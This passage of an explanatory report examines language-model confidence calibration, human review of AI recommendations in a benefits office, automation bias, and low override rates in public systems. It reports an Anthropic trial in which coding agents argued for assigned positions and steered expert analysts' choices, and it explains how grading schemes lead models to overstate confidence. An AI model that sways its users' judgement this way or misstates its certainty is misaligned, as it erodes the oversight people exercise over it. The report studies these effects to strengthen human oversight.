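The 95% guarantee applies to the average across all claims, not to any particular claim. The sets could cover 98% of the 900 ordinary claims and only 68% of the 100 from the self-employed and still reach 95% overall. The office can run the procedure separately for each group if it has enough past claims in each.

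Sets that name a single outcome look the most certain, and an official is most likely to accept them with little scrutiny, but they can be wrong more often than the guarantee suggests. Suppose a weak model returns "grant or refuse" for half of 1,000 claims. Those 500 sets can't be wrong, so the 50 misses that the guarantee allows could all fall on the other 500. The single-outcome sets would then be wrong 10% of the time, twice the advertised 5%.

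### Getting a confidence figure from a language model

A simple statistical model calculates a probability as part of its normal operation, but a language model produces text, and engineers have to extract a confidence figure from it.

One way to estimate a language model's uncertainty is to use the probabilities it computes, at each step, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, an engineer can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. For a free-text answer, the engineer can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true". Commercial developers often withhold these probabilities from customers. The probabilities can also be misleading for models that reason at length before they answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) found that such a model usually commits to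 an answer during its reasoning, which inflates the probability of the final words.

Another method is to run the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This multiplies the computation needed, and a model that makes the same mistake every time looks certain. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 estimated the chance that a learner would get each step of a problem right. Its estimates from repeated runs correlated at about 0.77, so they were fairly stable. But they were too high by 33 percentage points on average, or by 47 when the model received more context. Their correlation with what the learners did was 0.10 at best.

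The easiest method is to ask the model for a percentage, which works with any product. That percentage is itself generated text, and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a language model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. Some researchers have found stated percentages less accurate than the model's internal probabilities, while others have found them better calibrated than those probabilities in models trained on human ratings.

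#### How well current models do

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time. The error depended on difficulty. Models were underconfident on easy science questions and overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test. People often show the same pattern.

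To vary the difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues gave the models a person's sex and minimum age and asked them to guess the age of death. The models also had to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which the researchers could check against American life tables. On the hardest version, the models averaged 34% confidence when the true probability was about 10%. Over the whole test, the five models sold as reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six chat models, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 against 0.150.

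More recent models vary widely in how well they state their uncertainty. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) reported results for 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some required careful calculation or spatial reasoning, and others asked for things a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and stated a confidence either near 25% or above 80% for nearly all its answers.

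A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, about the same as the best models, although one volunteer is too few to represent people generally. ffrench-Constant and colleagues concluded that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but their evidence is thin because the two models they compare have the same Brier score to three decimal places. The spread among the 15 models is more informative. Flash-Lite was one of Google's newer models and did worse than the company's previous generation, so an office can't assume that an upgrade, or a cheaper version of a good model, will be as well calibrated as the model it replaces.

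### Why models overstate their confidence

Much of the overconfidence seems to arise late in training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why this stage tends to produce calibrated probabilities. If a model systematically gave likely answers too much probability, shifting some of it to other answers would improve its training score, so training tends to make that shift. The paper also reproduces OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but noticeably less so after reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for preferred answers.

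*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on instructions and human ratings pushes stated confidence further towards certainty. It also reports that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about their own accuracy, but that this information is almost unrelated to the percentage they state. Calibration improved considerably when the researchers read the internal signal and steered the stated figure to match it. An official may therefore be looking at a poor figure when the same model contains a better one. Retrieving it requires access to the model's internals, which most deployers don't have.

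#### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, blame how the field grades its models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for an answer containing invented facts.

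They propose to print a confidence target *t* in the instructions of each test and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer that is right with probability *p* then earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, and one that is 95% sure would gain half a point.

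The argument about incentives is sound, and it applies to any office that picks a supplier by accuracy alone. New scoring rules are less certain to fix the problem in practice, because Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under them, and developers would have to accept lower scores on familiar leaderboards while their competitors' models kept guessing.

#### Training with a proper scoring rule

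Damani and colleagues changed the reward in training itself. Their model gave an answer and a confidence *q*, and received

reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²,

where *y* is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected penalty is smallest when *q* = *p*. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 at a stated 70% and 0.30 at a stated 100%. With honest confidence, the expected reward comes to *p*², which increases with *p*, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The penalty alone would not have that effect, because a model could give a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence and get a perfect score.

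The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Training with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward gave 63.0% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37. With the new reward, accuracy was 62.1% and the ECE fell to 0.03. Telling the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered the ECE only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the new reward.

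On six other sets of questions, the new method's ECE was 0.21, much better than the 0.46 of ordinary training but seven times the error on the questions the model was trained on. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random from those six sets, the model had assigned higher confidence to the right one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A supplier who advertises an ECE of 0.03 may well have measured it on questions similar to the training data.

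Researchers are still working on the method. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models tend to use only a few confidence values when this kind of training begins, so they rarely try others and learn little about them. Teaching models to use a wider range before this training improved calibration across 16 tests. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier penalty and has the model rate its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

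### Letting confidence decide who decides

The office can also use a calibrated confidence figure to choose which claims the official reviews. Suppose a wrong decision costs £50, a review costs £5, and review catches every error. Skipping the review of a recommendation at confidence *p* costs (1 − *p*) × £50 on average, so a review saves money on average when *p* is below 90%.

With the model that states 98% for 800 claims and 68% for the other 200, the monthly costs are:

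| Policy | Reviews | Remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every claim | £5,000 | £0 | £5,000 |
| Review no claims | £0 | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| Review claims below 90% | £1,000 | £800 | £1,800 |

The model that gives 92% confidence for every claim is always above the threshold, so the rule sends no claims to review and the office pays £4,000. The other model makes the same number of errors but saves the office £2,200 a month.

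Overconfidence undoes the saving. If a model's stated confidence is 95% on claims that it gets right only 80% of the time, the rule lets those claims skip the official's review. Each skipped review saves £5 but leads to an average loss of £10 that the review would have prevented, so the office is £5 worse off per claim.

The threshold also depends on the reviewer. If the official catches 60% of wrong recommendations and overturns 5% of right ones, as in the earlier calculation, a review is worth its cost only when *p* is below about 77%. Another factor is whose losses the office counts. A wrongful refusal may cost the office £50 in appeals work, while the claimant may lose his flat. If the office values that error at £200, it should review any refusal with *p* below 97.5%. A contract should state these values, since whoever sets them decides how many people get a human review. If the contract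 reserves refusals for people on other grounds, such as accountability, the threshold must not apply to them.

#### Learning to defer

A threshold doesn't account for whether the official would do better on the claims she receives. David Madras and colleagues addressed this in 2018 with "learning to defer", in which a system learns from past cases when to predict and when to pass the case to a person. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag trained a classifier together with a "rejector", a second component that makes this choice. If all errors count equally, the best rule is to pass a claim to the official when she is more likely than the model to be right about it.

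Suppose the model is 70% sure about one claim and 90% sure about another. The official gets claims like the first right 60% of the time, because they depend on a complicated calculation, and claims like the second right 95% of the time. A system trained by learning to defer would decide the first claim and send her the second. A rule that sends her only the claims on which the model is less than 80% sure would do the reverse, making errors more likely on both.

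The rejector requires detailed information about the official. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that it has to be calibrated finely enough to identify which cases the official would decide better and which the system would, and that this becomes harder as the official's expertise grows. It becomes impossible when she uses information that the system can't observe. She may settle a claim in two minutes by telephoning a landlord, for example, but the system can't predict from the file which calls will be worth making. This is a serious limitation, because such information is one of the best reasons to involve her. Her record may also stop being a good guide to her performance once the system sends her only difficult claims all day.

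A more recent proposal is to send a person part of a case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divided the review of scientific papers into ten aspects, such as originality and the rigour of the evidence. They had a language model assess all ten and used a rule to choose which aspects a human should also judge. The rule gives priority to aspects where human judgements vary in ways that the AI's scores don't predict, and where that variation affects the final result. Human judgement therefore adds little when an AI marks every paper too generously but ranks them as people do, and much more when it gives every paper nearly the same mark. Nearly identical marks don't show which papers people would rate higher, much as stating 92% confidence in every claim doesn't show which claims are more likely to be wrong.

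Across 3,408 conference submissions, human judgements on three aspects predicted reviewers' average scores almost as well as judgements on all ten. For the benefits office, this would mean asking the official whether a medical letter is convincing and leaving the software to add up income. A language model extracted the human judgements from existing reviews, so nobody has yet shown that reviewers asked about only three aspects would perform as well. The study also didn't test whether the reviewers' scores were right, only how well they could be predicted.

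### What people make of stated uncertainty

All of this matters less if people misread the figure or never see one. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants saw questions with a language model's answer and explanation, but not its internal confidence, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. They overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its normal explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better.

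UC Irvine (2025) described two gaps when it announced the published version. The calibration gap is the difference between the model's confidence and people's confidence in it. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well those two kinds of confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers had the model begin its explanation with wording that matched its internal confidence, such as a statement that it was unsure.

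The 301 participants across the main experiments mostly lacked expertise in the subjects, so they had little to go on except the explanation. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so participants who expected normal performance would have overestimated the models even if they had read every explanation sensibly. The effect of length is harder to attribute to the study's design, and it is a problem for an office whose software writes a fluent page of reasons for every recommendation.

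The exact words matter too. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more answers right, apparently because they followed fewer of its mistakes. An impersonal phrase like "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Such a phrase helps only if the system reserves it for doubtful answers. If every recommendation starts with it, the official can't tell which ones are doubtful, just as when every claim is marked 92%.

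The evidence for stating uncertainty as a percentage is less encouraging. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments and found that showing an AI's confidence made no significant difference. Nalisnick and colleagues cite one study in which people benefited from confidence scores whether or not the scores were calibrated, and another in which people tended to do better with deliberately skewed scores than with accurate ones.

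### When calibrated confidence leads to worse decisions

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, offered an explanation for these results. They assumed that a rational person trusts a prediction more when the stated confidence is higher. They proved that in some situations nobody who behaves this way can make the best decisions, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is reliable on average.

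Suppose the model gives each claimant either a 60% or an 80% probability of being entitled to benefits, and the official forms her own view from the documents and a telephone call. The table shows how many of 1,000 claimants are actually entitled.

| | Official is doubtful | Official is fairly sure |
|---|---|---|
| Model states 60% | 140 of 250 (56%) | 160 of 250 (64%) |
| Model states 80% | 40 of 100 (40%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |

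The model is calibrated, since 300 of the 500 claimants it puts at 60% are entitled, as are 400 of the 500 it puts at 80%. The official's view is informative too. But among the claimants she doubts, those at 80% are less likely to be entitled than those at 60%. This could happen if the model gives 80% to files with complete paperwork and 60% to files with documents missing. She would then doubt a complete file because she had noticed something the model has no data on, such as a landlord who has never heard of the tenant. Her doubts about an incomplete file would usually come from the missing documents, which the model's estimate already reflects.

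The best policy is to refuse the doubtful claims at 80% and grant everything else, which gets 720 decisions right. An official who trusts higher figures more would never refuse a claim at 80% that she would grant at 60%, so the best she can do is grant every claim, which gets 700 right. To do better, she would have to learn that a higher figure should sometimes make her more suspicious, and few people would learn that from experience.

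The remedy is to align the model's confidence with the official's, so that at any given level of her confidence, a higher figure from the model means a higher chance of entitlement. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that multicalibration with respect to her confidence is enough for this. In the example, the software would ask for her view and then show 56%, 64%, 40% or 90%, and she could follow the number. The office would have to record her view before she saw the recommendation, which would also protect her from anchoring on it.

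*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment with 703 people on whether an AI's stated confidence is more useful when it matches people's own impressions. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, and could revise the guess after seeing the AI's confidence. In three groups the AI was perfectly calibrated, but the researchers biased which cards players saw to vary how closely the players' impressions matched the AI's confidence. Among players whose first guess was poor, those in the groups with a closer match ended with the best guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points.

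The researchers compared players whose first guesses were equally good, but those groups also saw different cards, so alignment may not account for the whole difference. A fourth group provides a cleaner comparison, because its players saw cards biased in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but the AI's confidence was recalibrated to suit them. The improvement was only about 2 percentage points. The theory explains why a calibrated number can fail, but on this evidence an office shouldn't expect much from recalibrating it, especially as an official's confidence is probably harder to record consistently than a guess about cards.

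### What a disclosure clause should specify

Michael and colleagues quote the notice that OpenAI shows its users: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The notice applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check. A contract that requires the system to "communicate its uncertainty" is hardly better, because a supplier can comply by displaying a number that no one has tested.

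A useful clause specifies the population, period and subgroup that the number covers, and names whoever checks it. For the benefits office, it might require a statement like this: "From January to June, the current version of the model recommended refusal at 85% to 95% confidence on 1,200 housing claims. Experienced officials who had not seen the recommendations decided a random 300 of these claims again and agreed with the model on 261, or 87%. For self-employed claimants, they agreed on 33 of 50, or 66%. The council's auditor drew the sample." This tells an official that she should check a recommendation to refuse a self-employed claimant more carefully, whatever percentage the screen shows.

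The population has to be the office's own claims. A developer's results on trivia or examination questions are not a substitute, because calibration can get much worse on different material, as it did in the models that Damani and colleagues trained. The period matters because rules, claimants and model versions change, so the clause should make the figures expire after a set time and whenever the supplier updates the model. The subgroups should include people for whom the office has reason to expect more errors, with the number of cases beside each rate. With fifty claims, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, which is wide but still narrow enough to show that the 90% figure is wrong for the self-employed.

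The developer shouldn't be the only one to check the system's confidence figures, since it sells the product partly on them, and a manager who wants to close more claims has a reason to prefer high ones. The clause should also specify what happens if the check fails. The simplest rule is to stop applying the confidence threshold and have people review every claim in the affected group until a new check succeeds.

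Whoever checks also needs a random sample of the claims that nobody reviewed. Seeded-error tests, covered in a later section, measure whether officials catch mistakes in the claims they see, but not how many mistakes are in claims that skipped review because the model's stated confidence was 95%. If the office examines only low-confidence claims, it will never find out how often decisions on the others were wrong, and an overconfident model does most of its harm in those decisions.

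## Why reviewers approve what the model proposes

A confidence threshold can be used to send doubtful claims to an official, but her review is worth doing only if she might reject the recommendation. Aghion and Tirole showed with their model that approving without checking is sometimes reasonable. But people also approve recommendations that they had the knowledge and documents to reject. They do so for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

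### The first answer seen

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number or answer one has already seen and adjust it too little. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the listing price influenced them as much as it did undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

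A listing price carries some information, so the agents had reason to give it some weight. *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested the effect of a number that plainly had nothing to do with the case. A small sample of German legal professionals threw a pair of loaded dice before proposing a sentence in a fictional case. Those who threw a 9 proposed about eight months on average, and those who threw a 3 proposed about five.

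A model's recommendation is a much better guide than a roll of the dice, so it is harder for an official to notice when she has given it too much weight. If she sees "refuse" before she opens the file, she will probably read the file to decide whether a refusal would be reasonable. A claim with one missing payslip may then look refusable, although she would have asked for the payslip and granted the claim if she had read the documents first.

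### How a review can repeat the model's prior

Suppose the model puts the probability that refusing a claim is right at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The official then phones the landlord, about whom the model has no information, and hears something that is three times as likely if the claim is valid as if it isn't. She should divide the odds by 3, which gives 4 to 3, or a 57% probability that refusal is right.

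In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards found that people usually revise a probability in the right direction but not far enough. If the official gives the call only the square root of its proper weight, she divides the odds by about 1.73 instead of 3, and the probability falls only to 70%. If her office considers a wrongful refusal twice as bad as a wrongful payment, she should refuse only when the probability is above 67%, so at 70% she refuses a claim she should have granted.

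Now suppose she rereads the file instead of making a call. It contains an adverse letter, which is three times as likely to be there if the claim is invalid as if it is valid. The model already used the letter to arrive at 80%. If she counts it again, she multiplies the odds by 3 and becomes 92% sure that the claim is invalid.

| What the official does | Odds that refusal is right | Probability |
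|---|---|---|
| Accepts the model's figure | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Gives the landlord's evidence its full weight | 4 to 3 | 57% |
| Gives the landlord's evidence too little weight | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| Counts the adverse letter a second time | 12 to 1 | 92% |

In the last case, the reviewer has learned nothing new, yet she would honestly describe her review as a careful check that confirmed the recommendation. The radiologists in a study by Agarwal and colleagues made a similar mistake by treating an AI's predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves.

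The 80% also includes the model's prior, its estimate from general patterns in its training data before any evidence about this claimant. Without the letter, the model's odds that refusal is right would have been 4 to 3. Suppose those odds are too high because officials in the past refused too many claims of this kind, and they should have been 1 to 2. The letter would then raise them to 3 to 2 and the telephone call would bring them back to 1 to 2, a 33% probability that refusal is right. An official who starts from the model's 80% and weighs the call perfectly still ends at 57%, because she has carried over the past officials' error. To correct it, she would have to know how often claims like this one turn out to be valid, which she can't learn from a single file.

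### Trained people and wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency, despite contrary evidence, to follow an automated recommendation or overlook a problem the system did not flag. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews earlier research that distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. An official makes an error of commission if she refuses a claim on the model's advice even though a letter in the file resolves the issue it raised. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a forged document because the software raised no alert.

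Training people in the weaknesses of AI is an obvious protection against both. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

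Doctors given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The gap was 18.3 points for naming the right diagnosis as the most likely one.

The training evidently didn't fully protect the doctors from errors in the AI's advice, but without an untrained group, there is no way to tell whether it helped. The comparison group got good advice on the same three cases, so part of its lead over the other doctors may reflect that help rather than harm from the errors. A group with no AI advice would have separated the two effects.

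A randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), cited in *AI Consilium*'s (2026) review of medical AI, found that 457 clinicians got 73% of diagnoses right without AI. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they had advice from a systematically biased model.

Skill doesn't reliably protect reviewers either. The Transmitter also reports on 50 professional mammography readers who interpreted cases with and without a computer-aided detection tool. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the tool, probably because it often left those cancers unmarked and the readers took unmarked areas to be clear.

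A reviewer sometimes sees nothing that contradicts the model. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. The CVs were of similar quality, with names and memberships that indicated the applicant's race. Participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. According to HR Dive, their choices were as biased as a moderately biased AI's and slightly less biased than a severely biased one's.

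Because the applicants were about equally good, participants could defend each choice on its merits, and a moderate bias became visible only across many choices. Likewise, an official who reviews one claim at a time can defend each decision without seeing that the model refuses self-employed people too readily. The participants had no real vacancy to fill, so they may have followed the recommendations more readily than a recruiter would. But some followed the bias even though they considered the recommendations poor or unimportant, which suggests that scepticism is weak protection.

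### Errors that rarely appear

Half of the altered recommendations in the Pakistani trial were wrong, so the doctors had more opportunity to become suspicious than most reviewers get. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a target among other objects on a screen. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, apparently because people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner.

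Errors by a good model can be nearly as rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of these, or about 1 in 44. In 477 readings, about four times as many, pathologists reached the right diagnosis with the AI after getting it wrong without it. Their experience gave them good reason to trust the next prediction.

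A conscientious official can learn the same lesson from her own checks. Suppose she investigates whenever an income figure doesn't match a bank statement, which happens in 60% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones. Each month she investigates 48 wrong recommendations and 92 right ones, so the model turns out to be right about two times out of three. If the developer halves the model's errors from 80 to 40 a month, she investigates 24 wrong recommendations and 96 right ones, and the model is right four times out of five. A mismatch is still six times as likely in a wrong recommendation as in a right one, but her experience gives her more reason to think she is wasting her time.

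### Too little time to disagree

Adults read English at roughly 240 words a minute, so if a claimant sends 40 pages of 300 words each, reading them takes about 50 minutes. The benefits official has less than ten minutes for each claim, so she can read either the model's summary or less than a fifth of the documents. Disagreeing with the model takes longer still, because she has to find the passage it misread and work out how the error affects the claim.

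Research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that time pressure and complex tasks increase reliance on automated advice. AI can also create time pressure by producing work faster than people can read it. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce.

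In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue that such volumes leave reviewers to choose between rubber-stamping the work and passing the review to more AI agents. A reviewer could also read a sample properly. The office would then have to admit that no person has reviewed the rest, which is more accurate than signing everything but may not satisfy a rule that requires a signature on every item.

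### Explanations and arguments

Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School and her colleagues tested whether people catch more of a model's errors when they can see its reasons (*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, 2025). In the study, 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 entries to a global health competition. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some also saw its written reasons.

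Over 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to choose what the AI recommended than those who never saw its recommendations. The effect was strongest when the AI advised rejection. In an earlier version of the paper, evaluators who saw the AI's reasons followed it 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria than those who saw only its recommendation, but there was no significant difference on objective criteria.

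Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, judged against later in-depth reviews by experts. But the written reasons increased agreement without improving the decisions further, and may have led evaluators to reject more of the promising entries.

When Jabbour and colleagues gave some clinicians images marking the areas behind the biased model's diagnosis, the clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. *AI Consilium* also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues, which found that explanations made doctors agree more with proposed diagnoses, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

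This probably happens because a language model usually writes an explanation to support the answer it has given. The official can easily judge whether the stated reasons would justify a refusal, but she has to open the file to find out whether they are true. If the software has lost a tenancy agreement, "the claimant did not supply a tenancy agreement" would justify a refusal even though it is untrue. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations can add to the effect.

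Wilson and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice rather than increasing it, and one in which they were more valuable for difficult tasks. Explanations are most likely to help when checking them takes less work than deciding the case from the beginning, for example when each statement links to the page it came from.

#### An agent with a preference

An AI agent that works alongside someone for an hour has many more chances to argue for its view. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), from Anthropic, describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment* that one choice was whether to measure the harvest per hectare or per dollar spent.

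Each of four such choices had two defensible options, and the researchers randomly assigned one to each agent without telling the analysts. The agent had to argue for its option without misrepresenting the data, and to abandon it if the evidence went against it. On average, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

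Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on the trial, reports that analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued for its own changed their choice in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one of their answers, sometimes almost word for word, while 15% said the arguments came from an AI. Of those who completed a final questionnaire, 52% considered the final recommendation more their own judgement than the agent's.

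When an office asks an official to give reasons for accepting a recommendation, she may repeat the model's reasons in slightly different words and sincerely believe that she thought of them.

Neither option in the trial was wrong, so the results don't show that the analysts made mistakes. A person without a strong view can sensibly follow a good argument. The researchers also strengthened the agents' preferences on purpose to measure their influence, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, so an agent in ordinary use may have less effect.

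The agent also had less influence once the analysts had numerical results and a set threshold for success to compare its advice with, although its earlier advice may have affected those results. When the agent favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of the analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative.

### Who gets the blame

Officials could make all of these mistakes even if they cared only about getting decisions right, but they also have jobs to protect. An official who follows a wrong recommendation can blame the model, while one who overrides a correct recommendation leaves a record that she had the right answer and rejected it.

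If a wrong override would harm an official's career four times as much as a wrong approval, she protects herself best by overriding only when she is more than 80% sure that the model is wrong. At 80%, the two risks are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). She would therefore approve a refusal that she correctly judged 70% likely to be wrong, and the claimant would lose a claim he probably deserved.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, found some basis for such fears. They asked 2,000 US adults to judge, as jurors might, a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended the standard dose, people judged the doctor more favourably if he had accepted the advice than if he had rejected it and given an unusual dose. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, a doctor who rejected it and gave the standard one got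 no comparable protection. Agreeing with the AI therefore seems to have helped the doctor, apart from any credit he got for following normal practice.

Accountability can also make people more careful. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. The effect probably depends on what people have to answer for. Officials who must defend the accuracy of their decisions have a reason to read the case file. If they must defend only their disagreements with the model, they have a reason to agree with it. The Home Office's immigration tool gives officials this reason to agree, because it requires written reasons only when they reject a recommendation.

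### Override rates and review times in practice

Public records from several countries show that staff seldom depart from a system's result. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Staff could change the profile, but official figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, indicate that they did so in about 0.6% of cases. The group attributed this to staff's lack of time, fear of their supervisors' reaction and belief that the computer was objective. The government dropped the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal found its legal basis inadequate.

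Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that someone will attack a partner or former partner again. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the automatic risk level in 95% of cases. They could raise the level but not lower it. In Catalonia, prison staff use RisCanvi to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, and *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that they departed from its result in 3.2% of cases.

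ProPublica (2023) reported, based on internal company documents, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting 50 denials took about ten seconds.

A class action filed in California in 2023 alleges that Cigna broke its legal duty to have doctors review claims individually. Cigna disputes this account. It says the software is a simple tool that matches procedures with diagnosis codes and does not use AI, and it points out that the reviews take place after treatment. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but the average doesn't establish how many of the denials were wrong.

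#### What an override rate leaves out

The override rates don't prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping either, because reviewers should seldom override a good model. A perfect reviewer would change 8% of the benefits model's recommendations, and only 0.6% if the model were right 99.4% of the time.

The same rate can also conceal very different work. Suppose three officials each review 1,000 recommendations, 80 of them wrong, and each overrides 40.

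| Official | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only wrong recommendations | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Is right half the time | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Picks recommendations at random | 3 | 37 | 114 |

A manager who saw only the 4% override rate would think the reviewers were equally diligent. The same kind of difference was also not visible in the override rates of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied.

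A low override rate does limit how many errors reviewers can have corrected. If the benefits officials changed only 0.6% of recommendations, they corrected at most 6 of the 80 errors. To know this, the office needs an independent estimate of the number of errors, which is hard to get for some systems. If VioGén rates a woman as high risk and nobody attacks her while she is under police protection, nobody can tell from the outcome whether the score was too high or the protection worked.

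The log can also fail to record disagreement. Officers could not lower a VioGén score they thought was too high, so the 95% does not measure how often they thought this. In a benefits office, an official might reword an entry about a claimant's circumstances until the model recommends what she wants, and the log would then record her as agreeing with the model.

### Reviewers who reject wrong advice

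A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a rare chance to see how experienced staff respond to wrong scores. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of being placed outside the home is 18 or more, the tool marks the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

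The fault made the software miscalculate some of its inputs, often as zero when a family had a relevant history. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen in 11,802 referrals.

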